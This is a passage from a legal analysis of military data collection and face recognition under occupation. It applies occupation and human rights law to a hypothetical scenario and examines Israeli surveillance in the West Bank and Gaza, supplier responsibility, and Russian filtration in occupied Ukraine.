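Parts of this case resemble Israeli practice in the West Bank and Russian screening in Ukraine, but its evidence is much better than a real court could expect. *Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, a post on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out that outsiders can rarely judge what an army's security requires, because the army keeps the relevant information secret.

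### Security weighed against ordinary life

State A's troops hold the ground, so it is plainly an occupier. Rerouting the traffic alone would not have made it one.

Grote interprets the duty to ensure public order and civil life in Article 43 of the Hague Regulations as requiring proportionality. A security measure must have a legitimate aim, such as protecting troops or residents, and be the least intrusive way to credibly achieve it. The army must also weigh its security against the interests of the population. Questions about sexual orientation fail this test immediately because they have no clear link to security. Grote finds the programme partly incompatible with Article 43.

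Article 43 does not contain the phrase "least intrusive", so an army could argue for more latitude. But even a lenient reading would rule out questions that serve no security purpose. Whether the rest of the programme passes the test depends on how strictly a court applies it.

Article 43 also has a gap. EJIL:Talk! explains that the article protects personal data only if collecting the data disturbs social and economic life. Daily stops visibly disturb that life, but secret interception may not do so until people find out about it or soldiers arrest someone over a message.

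Even a fairly accurate security score could flag mostly people who are not insurgents. Suppose the territory has a million inhabitants, of whom 500 are insurgents, and the algorithm flags 80% of the insurgents and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 400 insurgents and 9,995 other people, so only about one flagged person in 26 is an insurgent. Among people picked at random, the figure would be one in 2,000, so an investigator might reasonably use the score to decide whose file to open first. It would be a poor basis for refusing travel permits, since about 25 uninvolved people would lose theirs for every insurgent who did. These error rates are also optimistic, because an army has few confirmed insurgents from whom the software could learn, and the ones it has caught may not resemble the ones it has missed.

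### Two readings of "respect for the person"

Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupier to treat protected persons humanely and to respect their persons, honour, family rights, religion and customs. The article also allows necessary security measures, so an occupier may limit some of these protections, but in Grote's analysis it may never remove any of them entirely.

On a broad reading, respect for the person includes private life, so intercepting everyone's private messages destroys the core of the right, and security cannot justify it. On a narrow reading, the phrase protects a person's moral integrity and ability to lead an ordinary social and family life, so a lawyer has to show how the surveillance affects people. Grote concludes that the interception is unlawful on this reading too, because security measures must still be necessary and not arbitrary, and indiscriminate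 collection meets neither requirement.

The broad reading has some historical support. *Biometric Surveillance and the Law of Occupation* (Lillieroth Charalambous, 2026) traces protection of the private sphere to the Lieber Code, the instructions issued to the Union army in the American Civil War. The code treated disturbance of civilians' private relations as exceptional, although Union troops searched houses, required travel passes and intercepted suspects' letters. This history shows an old concern for homes and families, but it is weaker evidence that the negotiators of 1949 meant to protect information about people. EJIL:Talk! considers the broad reading possible but not the only plausible one.

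The ICRC's 2025 Commentary offers some support by analogy. According to Just Security, the Commentary would let an army collect biometrics from internees only in proportion to a legitimate purpose, and with security that matches the sensitivity of the data. People who are still free should hardly receive less protection than internees.

The daily questioning breaches Article 27 whether or not the article protects private life, because it has already kept people from visiting their relatives. The finding against the interception is less secure. It is strong if Article 27 protects private life, but otherwise it depends on rejecting State A's claim of necessity.

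Article 27 also forbids exposing protected persons to public curiosity. EJIL:Talk! takes this to cover sharing recognisable pictures of them with anyone who does not need to see them. If every soldier with the app could browse photographs of everyone in the town, State A would have trouble meeting even this modest rule.

### Coercion to obtain information

Article 31 is most directly relevant to the checkpoints. It prohibits physical or moral coercion against protected persons, "in particular to obtain information from them or from third parties". Suppose a soldier asks a woman about her brother's politics. The soldier makes no threat, but she cannot get to work until the soldier lets her through.

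A workable middle position, based on reading Articles 27 and 31 together, is that soldiers may compel people to stop and identify themselves but may not penalise them for refusing to answer anything else. There is little authority for this position. Treating any question from an armed soldier who controls the road as coercion would make Article 31 forbid nearly all identity checks, which Article 27 allows, but counting only explicit threats would leave Article 31 with very little effect at a checkpoint. Housen-Couriel and Lubin (2025), in *Digital Rights in Armed Conflict and the Ukraine v. Russia Decision*, criticise the European Court of Human Rights for leaving this balance unexplained.

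The security score could penalize people who refuse, even if no soldier threatens them. If a refusal worsens the woman's score, and the score decides who gets a travel permit, she could be denied one a few weeks later at a different office. To comply with Article 31, an army would have to keep refusals out of the score.

The law is clearer on questions about the other side's army. Article 44 of the Hague Regulations forbids an occupier to force inhabitants to give information about it, so soldiers may not make the woman say where her brother's unit is stationed. But the interception forces nobody to speak, and Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention is a weak argument against it.

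### When data collection becomes collective punishment

Article 33 prohibits punishing a protected person for an offence he or she has not personally committed, along with collective penalties and all measures of intimidation. Grote reads "punishment" widely enough to include harassment of a population. The difficult part is proving that the army meant to punish, and Grote looks for three signs:

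- Soldiers pick people without suspecting them individually.
- The length and severity of the measure fit a punitive purpose.
- The measure follows particular acts by civilians in a way that looks like retaliation.

State A shows all of these signs. Its soldiers question everyone, the programme has no end date, and the leaked note links the questioning to insurgent attacks. Grote concludes that the questioning most likely violates Article 33. This conclusion does not cover the interception, which is hard to call a punishment while people do not know about it.

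This finding depends on the facts more than any other in the scenario. Without the leaked note, State A could answer that checkpoints everywhere stop people without individual suspicion and that the programme is open-ended because the insurgency is. A lawyer would then need evidence of timing, which the army's database might contain, since such an app would normally record when and where each stop took place. If stops tripled in a village the day after a nearby attack, that would look like retaliation, but it could also be a sensible response to the risk of a second attack. To tell which, it would help to know whether the extra stops were on the roads the attackers had used or throughout the village, and whether they continued after the danger had passed.

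Property law is also unlikely to protect people's data. Grote thinks the collected data probably does not count as private property that the Hague Regulations protect from confiscation. The ICRC considers data to be property, but under a different article, which covers destruction. Just Security reports that the ICRC considers the law on pillage unsettled here, because people still have their files after an army copies them.

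### The right to privacy

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on civil liberties, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Collecting personal data is an interference even if nobody ever looks at it, so the surveillance needs a justification from the start, whereas under Article 43 someone must first show that the surveillance disrupted daily life.

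Argren (2024), in *What militaries need to know about data protection and the right*, notes that Article 17 does not spell out a test, unlike the matching article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Grote applies a four-part test.

*Legal basis.* The law must state clearly and publicly when the authorities may collect data and by what procedure. State A relies on Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which give an occupier general powers and do not mention personal data. The programme therefore fails this requirement, and if the ICCPR applies, this is the firmest finding in the analysis. It is also the easiest failure to fix, because State A could publish a detailed order.

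*Legitimate aim.* Security qualifies. Making a population "pay the price" does not.

The questions about sexual orientation also fail the test of necessity and proportionality. On the interception, Grote relies on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR and requires a decision in each individual case, so no bulk programme can comply. The European Court of Human Rights is more permissive. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that bulk interception could be lawful if an independent body authorises it at the outset and it is supervised and later reviewed. State A has none of these safeguards, so its programme fails under both approaches. Whether a better-run programme could pass is still disputed.

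An interference must preserve the essence of the right, so it may not leave the right meaningless. Storing everything that a population writes and says online comes close to making the right meaningless, and Grote leaves open whether it does.

The European court's rulings are also relevant to security scores. EJIL:Talk! lists cases in which the court held that inaccurate data cannot serve a legitimate aim, that collecting irrelevant data is disproportionate, and that storage needs a time limit. An army that cannot show how often its score is wrong would have difficulty meeting the accuracy requirement.

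States may suspend some privacy obligations in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Argren doubts that this would help an army much, because national security is already a permitted reason for interfering with privacy. Suspension might temporarily relax procedures and time limits, but the measures would still be open to legal review.

### Does human rights law apply to an occupier?

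Some governments reject this part of the analysis. The United States holds that the ICCPR protects only people who are both within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Israel denies that the treaty applies in the West Bank and Gaza, arguing that human rights treaties protect citizens from their own government in peacetime. The ICJ disagreed in 2004, holding that the ICCPR covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction abroad, and that its drafters had not meant to let states escape their obligations by acting outside their borders. The court took the same position in 2005 on Uganda's occupation in the Congo, and the Human Rights Committee agrees. Legal authority is strongly against the American and Israeli view, but no court can compel either state to give it up.

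A more moderate objection is that human rights law applies but gives way to occupation law, because the more specific body of rules prevails under the principle of *lex specialis*. The ICJ applied this principle in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. According to Housen-Couriel and Lubin, several of the 26 states that intervened in Ukraine's case against Russia invited the European court to do the same. The court declined in its July 2025 judgment, holding that occupation law can guide the interpretation of human rights without displacing them.

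If occupation law prevails over human rights law, State A might not need a published law on data collection. Grote points out that it is unclear which body of law is more specific here, since occupation law covers occupiers in more detail and human rights law covers surveillance in more detail. Under Argren's definition, two rules conflict only if a state cannot obey both. State A can take security measures and also publish rules for them, so the two requirements do not conflict. Many countries publish their rules for tapping phones without revealing whose phones they tap, which weakens the objection that publication would warn the insurgents.

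The lack of a treaty rule on a practice is also a weak argument for its legality. In September 2022 Russia's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that Russia's screening of Ukrainians "has no clear definition under international humanitarian law". The European court held, in effect, that the absence of a prohibition did not excuse Russia from human rights law.

If State A were right and only occupation law applied, the daily questioning would still be unlawful, and the legality of the interception would depend on the disputed reading of Article 27. Residents would mostly lose procedural protections, including published rules, independent supervision and the right to find out what data the army holds on them. These protections matter because outsiders cannot check an army's claims of necessity. Lillieroth Charalambous finds that occupation law, human rights law and data protection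 law are converging on biometric privacy, but that gaps persist.

### Why data protection law and the EU AI Act rarely reach armies

In the scenario, both states have data protection laws modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but neither law helps the residents much. State B's law may still apply to a local hospital or phone company, but according to EJIL:Talk! it does not bind the occupier. State A's law probably exempts national security, as such laws usually do. A few states have voluntarily promised to apply their data protection law to their armed forces.

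The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It bans some practices that resemble State A's, such as certain kinds of social scoring and software that infers a person's political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a military system also used for law enforcement or humanitarian purposes is covered for that use. If an EU member state were the occupier and its army passed the scores to the civilian police, the Act could apply to what the police did with them. It would not normally apply to an occupier outside the EU that ran its own software in occupied territory.

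Convention 108+ would go further. The original Convention 108, a 1981 Council of Europe data protection treaty, allowed members to exclude whole categories of files, including military ones. Convention 108+, the 2018 revision, removes that option. Members could still make exceptions for defence, but only by law, as far as necessary and proportionate, and subject to independent and effective review. State A would have to justify each exception separately, and someone outside the army could examine the database.

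The revised treaty had not entered into force when EJIL:Talk! published its analysis, and it will bind only states that ratify it. Russia was a party to the original treaty in 2024, but that does not bind it to the revised one. Israel and the United States are not parties to either treaty.

### A lawful version of the programme

State A could keep part of what it built. It would start by publishing an order, in the residents' language, setting out what data soldiers may collect, to counter which threats, who may see it and when the army will delete it. The army's lawyers would then have to narrow the programme.

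The internet traffic would go back to its usual route. If the army suspected particular people of planning attacks, it could apply to intercept their communications. The military lawyers Marten Zwanenburg and Steven van de Put, whom Argren cites, argue that the supervisor cannot be in the chain of command of the officer who orders the surveillance. State A could try to keep bulk interception by adding the safeguards that the European court requires, but it would still violate the ICCPR as the Human Rights Committee interprets it.

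At checkpoints, soldiers could compare a traveller's card with a short list of wanted people and keep no record of anyone not on it. They would need a reason for each checkpoint, such as recent attacks on that road. A resident who had shown identification could leave without answering further questions, and soldiers would not ask about religion or sexual orientation.

The database would be limited to people whom the army individually suspects, and would record the source and date of each entry. It could include relatives only when they matter to a particular case. The army would stop scoring the general population. It might still use software to rank suspects' files for an officer to read, provided that the officer acts on the evidence in the file and the army measures how often the ranking is wrong.

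Residents would have a right to ask what data the army holds about them, to correct it, and to complain to a body outside the units that collected it. The army could refuse some requests for security reasons, and the complaints body would check those refusals. The data could be used only for the purpose in the order, a limit that Argren finds in data protection law, human rights law and the law of war. Zwanenburg and van de Put would require an army to delete its data by the end of the operation, which would fill a gap in occupation law about the copies a departing army holds.

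Targeted collection misses insurgents whom nobody suspects yet, as State A's generals would object. This matters little in Scenario 35, because collecting everyone's data has hardly reduced the attacks. If mass collection had stopped a series of bombings, the case for necessity would be much stronger. Even then, State A would have to drop the questions about sexual orientation and publish its rules. Whether it could keep intercepting everyone's messages would depend on whether the judges followed the Human Rights Committee or the European court.

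## Face recognition in the West Bank and Gaza

Israeli soldiers in the West Bank stop residents, photograph them and add the pictures to a central database, much as State A's soldiers do in Scenario 35. The Israeli army publishes little about this, so outsiders depend on former soldiers, residents, journalists and leaked documents. These sources agree fairly well on how the face recognition systems operate, but they provide much less information about how often the software is wrong or what happens to the people it picks out.

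### The Wolf Pack database and the Blue Wolf app

Wolf Pack is the Israeli army's database of Palestinians in the West Bank. According to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), a study of face recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem, the database holds photographs, addresses, relatives, number plates and permits, and records whether the authorities want to arrest someone. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, has access to it. Goodfriend's *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023) adds that each person has a security rating of red, yellow or green.

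Soldiers used to consult these records by radio. A lieutenant in the Civil Administration, the military body that handles Palestinians' permits, described the procedure to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of former Israeli soldiers that collects testimony. The patrol called its company, which called the brigade, which called a district office. An answer took 20 to 30 minutes, while the person being checked waited at the roadside.

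Blue Wolf, a phone app that the army introduced around 2020, shortened identity checks to a moment. The soldier scans the barcode on a Palestinian's smartcard or, if the person has only an ordinary identity card, their face. The app then shows whether the person has permits or is under restrictions. A first sergeant who served in Hebron told Breaking the Silence that it also shows colours, with yellow roughly meaning detain and red meaning arrest. The sergeant's unit once arrested a man on this basis and released him two hours later.

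Soldiers also use the app to fill the database. The same sergeant said that before a shift, officers asked for at least twenty "matches" (faces linked to names), and that soldiers needed no suspicion to photograph someone. Another sergeant told Breaking the Silence that the order was to collect ten. The soldiers photographed young men, but for women they photographed identity cards instead. Few people objected to four armed soldiers, and when someone did, an assertive squad commander took the picture anyway. According to Amnesty International, the app ranked units by the number of faces they collected, the best scores seem to have passed 1,000 a week, and commanders gave prizes.

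The Washington Post brought Blue Wolf to wide attention in November 2021, in an investigation that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. According to *Israel expands use of facial recognition tools in West Bank* (Levy, 2021), the military presented the app as another step in the fight against terrorism. The military had acknowledged the app in an instructional video but had still not officially confirmed its face recognition feature when Amnesty published its study. Several soldiers have independently described the feature, so there is little reason to doubt that it exists.

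Witnesses disagree about how much information the app shows soldiers. A Palestinian activist who had noticed soldiers' behaviour change after a scan told Amnesty that they see "all the information". The lieutenant described the information on the screen as very basic. The lieutenant had inside knowledge of the system, so this second account is probably the better guide to the app as it was in 2021, though the database behind the app holds more.

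Another system, White Wolf, checks Palestinian labourers at the entrances to Israeli settlements. Its users include the settlements' security coordinators, civilians appointed by the Ministry of Defence. According to the lieutenant, it shows which agency has restricted a person but not why.

### Through the turnstile in Hebron

A 1997 agreement left part of Hebron, known as H2, under full Israeli control. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live there. Many Palestinians have to pass Checkpoint 56 to reach work, school or a doctor, while settlers use other roads. Amnesty's researchers counted at least 24 cameras on the outside of the checkpoint.

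Red Wolf is the face recognition system at such checkpoints. The New Israel Fund, which gives grants to Breaking the Silence, published an interview with a reserve soldier who had operated it. The interview gives the following sequence:

1. Some 10 to 15 cameras photograph a person who enters, and the software compares the face with those it already knows.
2. If it recognises a regular passer-by, the soldier's screen turns green before the soldier has looked at any papers. The soldier then presses a button that releases the turnstile.
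3. Yellow means that the system does not know the person, and the soldier has to call divisional headquarters.
4. Red means that the authorities want the person. The soldier locks the checkpoint and calls for an arrest.

When the system does not recognise a face, the soldier can link the picture to an identity card, and after a few visits the software recognises the person on its own. Amnesty calls this training the algorithm, but the soldiers are probably only adding labelled photographs to the database, since a trained network can make templates of new faces without further training. Here too the army ran a competition for the most new names. Such a contest rewards speed over care, and if a soldier links a face to the wrong card, that person could be subjected to somebody else's restrictions.

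Three soldiers who served in Hebron support this account, and two residents told Amnesty that soldiers let them through without asking for papers. Amnesty first heard of Red Wolf there in 2022, but one of the sergeants who served in 2020 mentioned it by name.

Two further claims are inferences. Amnesty thinks Red Wolf very likely draws on Wolf Pack and Blue Wolf, because it displays similar information. It also suggests that the software may decide who passes with no human involved, partly because five interviewees suspected this. The reservist's account contradicts this, since a soldier released the turnstile. But a soldier who always presses the button on green and sends away anyone without a card makes little or no separate judgement.

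Amnesty's evidence has limits. It interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven of them in Hebron, and decided for security reasons not to approach Israeli officials during the research. It wrote to the Israeli government in April 2023 and had no reply by the time it published.

### The checkpoints in Gaza

After Israel's ground invasion in October 2023, Palestinians fleeing south from northern Gaza passed through military checkpoints. On 23 November, the UN humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering them to show identity cards and submit to what looked like face scans. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by Leiden University legal researcher Emelie Andersin, quotes that report. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs events from images, identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled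 cameras.

The New York Times published the fullest account in March 2024. According to The Intercept (2024), it named two tools: software from the Israeli company Corsight and the face search in Google Photos, a consumer product. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that intelligence staff uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos and searched for them in other images. They used Corsight to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. Corsight advertises that its software needs less than half of a face. In NIST's tests, even kiosk photographs raised the miss rate about 18-fold, so results from drone footage call for great caution.

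The Israeli army began using facial recognition in Gaza to look for Israeli hostages and later extended the search to people it linked to armed groups, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel is using facial recognition in Gaza*.

The best-known error involved the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, who had no ties to Hamas. Frenkel (2024), in *Report reveals Google & Corsight technologies used in Israel's expansive facial recognition*, recounts that on 19 November 2023 he was carrying his three-year-old son through a checkpoint when soldiers called him out of the crowd after the software identified him. They interrogated him and, by his account, beat him. Frenkel also reports that the system at times flagged other civilians as wanted militants. Nobody has published a count of such errors, and the public evidence does not show whether soldiers usually acted on a match alone.

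Andersin argues that forced scans may breach the ban on coercion in Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, especially because soldiers reportedly used gunfire to move people through the checkpoints. The argument depends on treating a face as "information". It is stronger against keeping the scans than against taking them, because an occupier is allowed to require people to identify themselves. Andersin also warns that a false match could be fatal if the army passed it to software that recommends targets, though the available reports do not establish that the army has done this.

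### The photographs sent to Amazon

On 16 November 2026 The Guardian reported that the army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in the first months of the war. A department called Rolling Stone, which keeps pictures of people in Gaza and the West Bank, told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted to analyse them with Rekognition, the company's image analysis service. The department is named after the army's central database on Palestinians, according to ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises The Guardian's findings, which rest on leaked documents and military sources.

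The Guardian also reported that the army used Rekognition early in the war to identify hostages and suspects. It is less clear what became of the 3.5 million photographs. Some may have come from the Gaza checkpoints, but the reporters could not establish this. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a digest of a Haaretz report, notes that the project may never have become operational. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the documents do not establish what match threshold the army set, whether people reviewed the results, or whether any result led to an arrest.

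Those gaps are the main complaint in *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* (Truzman, 2026), written for HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog. Truzman notes that the errors The Guardian cited from the New York Times concerned Corsight's software, not Amazon's, and says he used Rekognition himself to help identify three of the attackers of 7 October 2023. He is right that a match an analyst goes on to check is very different from one that leads directly to detention, but only the army knows how it used the matches.

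Truzman also notes that both reporters worked on *NAZA*, a documentary about Israeli surveillance and killing in Gaza, which The Guardian discloses in a note. According to ynet, The Guardian did not show the documents, but neither Amazon nor the army denied the upload. The army told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss its operational contracts. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that it had no "visibility" into what customers do in its cloud and would not discuss customers without their consent, but it denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. The evidence therefore establishes the upload fairly well, but not its consequences.

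Amazon advises public-safety users to set a similarity threshold of at least 99% and to have people verify the results. The score is the software's measure of how alike two pictures look, so a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance that they show the same person. In a collection of millions, several strangers may look very alike.

### A million scans and a hundred wanted people

Suppose cameras at a group of checkpoints scan a million passers-by, of whom 100 are on a wanted list. The system detects 95% of the wanted people and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 wanted people and about 1,000 others, so only about one alarm in 12 will be correct.

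A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, and it corresponds to a false match rate of one in 100,000 for each comparison with a list of 100 names. But almost everyone who passes is innocent, so even a small error rate among them outweighs the correct alarms. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Correct alarms | Wrong alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 wanted people pass; 95% detected; 0.1% false alarms | 95 | about 1,000 |
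| The same settings, but only five of the 100 pass | about 5 | about 1,000 |
| All 100 pass; stricter threshold, with 90% detected and 0.001% false alarms | 90 | about 10 |

The second row may be closer to a real checkpoint. The reservist who operated Red Wolf never saw a red light, and explained that wanted people know other routes. If that is typical, about one alarm in 200 would be right. The third row shows the better way to run a list. It misses five suspects but spares 990 people a stop, which suggests that the choice of threshold deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of software.

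Wrong alarms also affect some residents more than others. Commuters cross the same checkpoint many times, so a man who resembles somebody on the list may set off the alarm every morning. If clearing each alarm took half an hour, as the old radio checks did, the thousand wrong stops would take up about 500 hours of residents' time, and a few people might lose most of those hours. The army could reduce this by recording that it had cleared someone, but it would then be keeping one more file on an innocent person.

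The arithmetic assumes that soldiers treat an alarm as a reason to check. If they do, a false alarm causes only a delay. Abu Toha's case shows how much worse the outcome can be when soldiers assume the match is correct.

### Talbot's legal analysis

The most direct legal study of these systems is Rohan Talbot's *Automating occupation*, which the ICRC's journal published in November 2021, before the Red Wolf revelations and the war in Gaza. Talbot (2021) starts from occupation law, which lets an occupier use surveillance for control and security. The occupier must weigh this against the population's interests, which the treaties define only loosely. Talbot therefore finds occupation law flexible but incomplete, and supplements it with human rights law, which applies at the same time.

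Talbot uses much the same privacy test as Grote, under which a programme is unlawful if it fails any one condition. Talbot broadens the conditions to reflect occupation law, which gives an occupier more latitude than a domestic police force. Even so, Talbot concludes that what is known of Israel's use of face recognition appears on its face not to meet them.

The qualification "on its face" matters because Israel holds evidence about threats that outsiders cannot see. But soldiers' testimonies have since strengthened the case against the programme. They describe collection by quota, without suspicion, which is hard to present as necessary. The legal basis also looks weak because, as an activist told Amnesty, residents do not know what soldiers can see or how they will use it.

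Talbot is also concerned that face recognition may entrench an occupier's control while making it more remote and less dependent on troops. A checkpoint with cameras and one soldier attracts less notice than a patrol, but residents still need permission to pass. The ICJ later took the view that a state can occupy territory without keeping soldiers everywhere in it, which suggests that this change would not end Israel's duties as an occupier.

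### Israel's case, and where it holds

Israel's strongest argument for face recognition is that the attacks are real. After a wave of stabbings and alleged stabbings in 2015, it restricted access to most of H2, and the lieutenant counted three attempted stabbings in three months at one road junction, Gush Etzion. The lieutenant also described a stop there without Blue Wolf, in which an officer aimed a weapon at a Palestinian who was walking from a supermarket to meet a lift, and held him until word came that he could pass. A phone that can identify someone in seconds makes that encounter shorter and safer for both of them.

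Dany Tirza, a retired general who told Goodfriend how the army came to adopt biometrics, says that soldiers in the 2000s treated nearly every young single man as a possible attacker, searching and detaining people by profile, and still missed attackers who did not fit it. Biometrics, he said, would "find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". Tirza has a commercial interest, since he partners with Corsight to sell body cameras, but the aim is respectable and close to what the law requires.

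The hostage searches come closest to meeting the standard. Hamas and its allies had taken about 250 people, and analysts could compare footage with a short list of photographs that families had good reason to provide. A false match wasted some of an analyst's time but put nobody in detention. Necessity is easy to show, whichever company's software the army used. But the hostage searches cannot justify widening the programme to suspects in crowds, because the list grew, the people scanned had not chosen to take part, and a false match could lead to interrogation.

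Israel also disputes which treaties apply in the occupied territories. It rejects the ICCPR there and has long denied that the Fourth Geneva Convention formally applies, though it says it observes the Convention's humanitarian provisions. The ICJ rejected both positions in 2004. The dispute matters less because Israel's own Supreme Court requires proportionality. In the Beit Sourik case of 2004, which Talbot cites, the court treated the West Bank as territory under belligerent occupation. It struck down parts of the route Tirza had planned for Israel's separation barrier because the harm to villagers outweighed the security gained.

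Blue Wolf's quick checks would probably pass a test of that kind, but the enrolment drives probably would not. At the Gush Etzion junction, the officer could have learned all he needed to know from a card with a barcode, which the army could check without keeping everyone's face on file. Face recognition also does not solve the problem that Tirza described, because an attacker whom nobody suspects has a clean record and the software would show a green light.

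A database of everyone helps after an attack, when investigators have a video but no name. It also helps before an arrest, when soldiers need to know what a suspect looks like, a use one of the sergeants described. But the Rolling Stone department already holds millions of identity-card photographs, according to Bureau of AI. Pictures taken in the street only add newer images of the same people, a small gain to weigh against stopping residents to meet a quota. Breaking the Silence also told Amnesty that commanders wanted soldiers to take photographs to demonstrate their presence, an aim close to the intimidation that Article 33 forbids.

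Individual assessment is the other difficulty. A restriction may rest on a careful Shin Bet file about one man, and Israel can fairly refuse to show that file to a sergeant. But White Wolf does not tell the person enforcing the restriction the reason for it, so the labourer at the gate has no allegation to rebut. An internee can at least appeal under Article 78. The checkpoints also scan every Palestinian and no settlers, although settlers in Hebron have attacked Palestinians. Scanning only one population treats nationality as a sign of danger, which is the profiling that Tirza said biometrics would replace.

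Amnesty goes further and regards all use of face recognition to identify people in a crowd or at a checkpoint as mass surveillance, incompatible with human rights law. It also treats these systems as part of an apartheid regime. It accepts that some Israeli policies may have had legitimate security aims but finds them grossly disproportionate. A system with a short watchlist, strict thresholds and no stored faces may be defensible, so one can reject a general ban and still conclude that the programme in Hebron breaks the law.

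### What the suppliers owe

Occupation law binds the state, and a company that only sells it software is rarely its agent. The main standard for companies is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. Under these principles, a company should find out what harm its products may do, avoid contributing to it, and use its influence to try to stop customers from causing it. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship.

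A supplier's responsibility depends largely on what it knows and can change. Corsight sold software for recognising faces in poor conditions and had good reason to expect an army to use it that way. Google Photos is open to anyone, so Google may not have known that the army was using it until the press reported it. Amnesty found cameras made by Hikvision and TKH Security in East Jerusalem but could not establish who supplied the recognition software used with them.

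Israel signed a cloud contract with Amazon and Google in 2021, known as Project Nimbus and worth about $1.2 billion according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Biometric Update reported that the project's training documents listed face detection, object tracking and emotion analysis. Face detection finds faces in a picture without identifying them, but Amazon's Rekognition software can also identify them.

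AWS has a fair point about visibility, since few customers would want a cloud company to read their files, but The Guardian reported that the army told Amazon what it intended to do. A company that knows its customer plans to run face recognition on millions of people under occupation can ask which threshold applies, who reviews the matches and what happens to someone who disputes one, without opening any photographs. It could also make its advice on thresholds and human review a condition of the contract.

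In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. He said that Microsoft had examined its own business records, not the customer's content, and had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The review undercuts the claim that a cloud company can know nothing about how customers use its services, though Microsoft acted only after journalists had done much of the investigating.

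Campaigners want suppliers to withdraw. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, calls the upload further evidence of the industry's complicity, and Amnesty wants companies to stop supplying such technology and delete biometric data they acquired unlawfully. Withdrawing ends a company's own part in the harm, but the customer may move its data elsewhere. A company that stays and sets conditions keeps some influence, but only if it checks that they are met and is willing to leave. Either kind of pressure works only while Israel needs foreign suppliers. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned against relying on foreign AI companies and stressed the importance of independent data centres, according to The Jerusalem Post.

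## Identity papers and screening in Russian-occupied Ukraine

As far as outsiders can document, Russia's administration of occupied Ukraine has sorted people mainly by their papers and the contents of their phones, and much less by their faces. In September 2026 the Council of Europe's *Continued deterioration of human rights in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* cited a Ukrainian estimate that about 3.5 million Ukrainians still live there. Russia does not let independent monitors in, so the evidence comes largely from people who left, Russian court records, and the occupation authorities' own published decrees and notices.

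### Filtration

After the invasion of 24 February 2022, Russian forces and the separatist armed groups under their control began screening civilians who were leaving the fighting, a process that became known as filtration. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) sets out the evidence in detail. People queued at checkpoints or special sites, some of them for weeks, sleeping in cars or open fields. Officials photographed their faces, took finger and palm prints, and recorded their passport numbers and phone serial numbers.

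People had to hand over their phones and passcodes. Officials scrolled through photographs, messages and browsing history, looked for deleted material, and sometimes downloaded the phone's contents to a computer. They also asked mostly standard questions about relatives, political beliefs and the war. A picture of shelling damage or a Ukrainian flag could lead to harsher interrogation, detention and torture.

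Most people who passed screening received a travel voucher for Russia or a stamped certificate that they had given their fingerprints. Those who wanted to stay in occupied territory had to go home and apply for a permit to move around, which required another screening at a local police station.

Screening continued after the front settled. Since late 2022, displaced Ukrainians returning to occupied territory have had to travel through Russia, where the only entry point open to them is Sheremetyevo airport in Moscow. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) read the court records of 35 people who had appealed after border guards turned them away there, and all 35 had lost. According to its report *Forced displacement from territory of Ukraine occupied by the Russian Federation* (2026), guards refused some people because their phones held a Ukrainian soldier's number, and others because their phones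 held so little that the guards suspected the phones had been wiped. They refused a renovator because 171 contacts seemed too few for the trade. Many of those refused received entry bans of 20 to 50 years.

### How much of this is AI

There is strong evidence that Russia collected biometrics and phone data on a large scale. The court accepted that this collection had produced an extensive database, and thought it had probably helped Russia identify and watch opponents of the occupation. There is little evidence that Russia used AI. The court names no AI system in its account of filtration, and border guards scrolling through phones could have found the reasons for refusal that OHCHR lists. Neither source establishes that face recognition cameras operate in occupied towns or that software sorts the contents of phones.

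The number of people screened does not by itself prove that screening was automated. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in July 2022 that between 900,000 and 1.6 million Ukrainians had been through filtration and related transfers, as Housen-Couriel and Lubin report. Other estimates give about 21 sites. If those sites had handled a million people in 140 days, each would have seen about 340 a day. At 20 minutes a person, about 14 officials at each site, working eight-hour shifts, could have done the work by hand.

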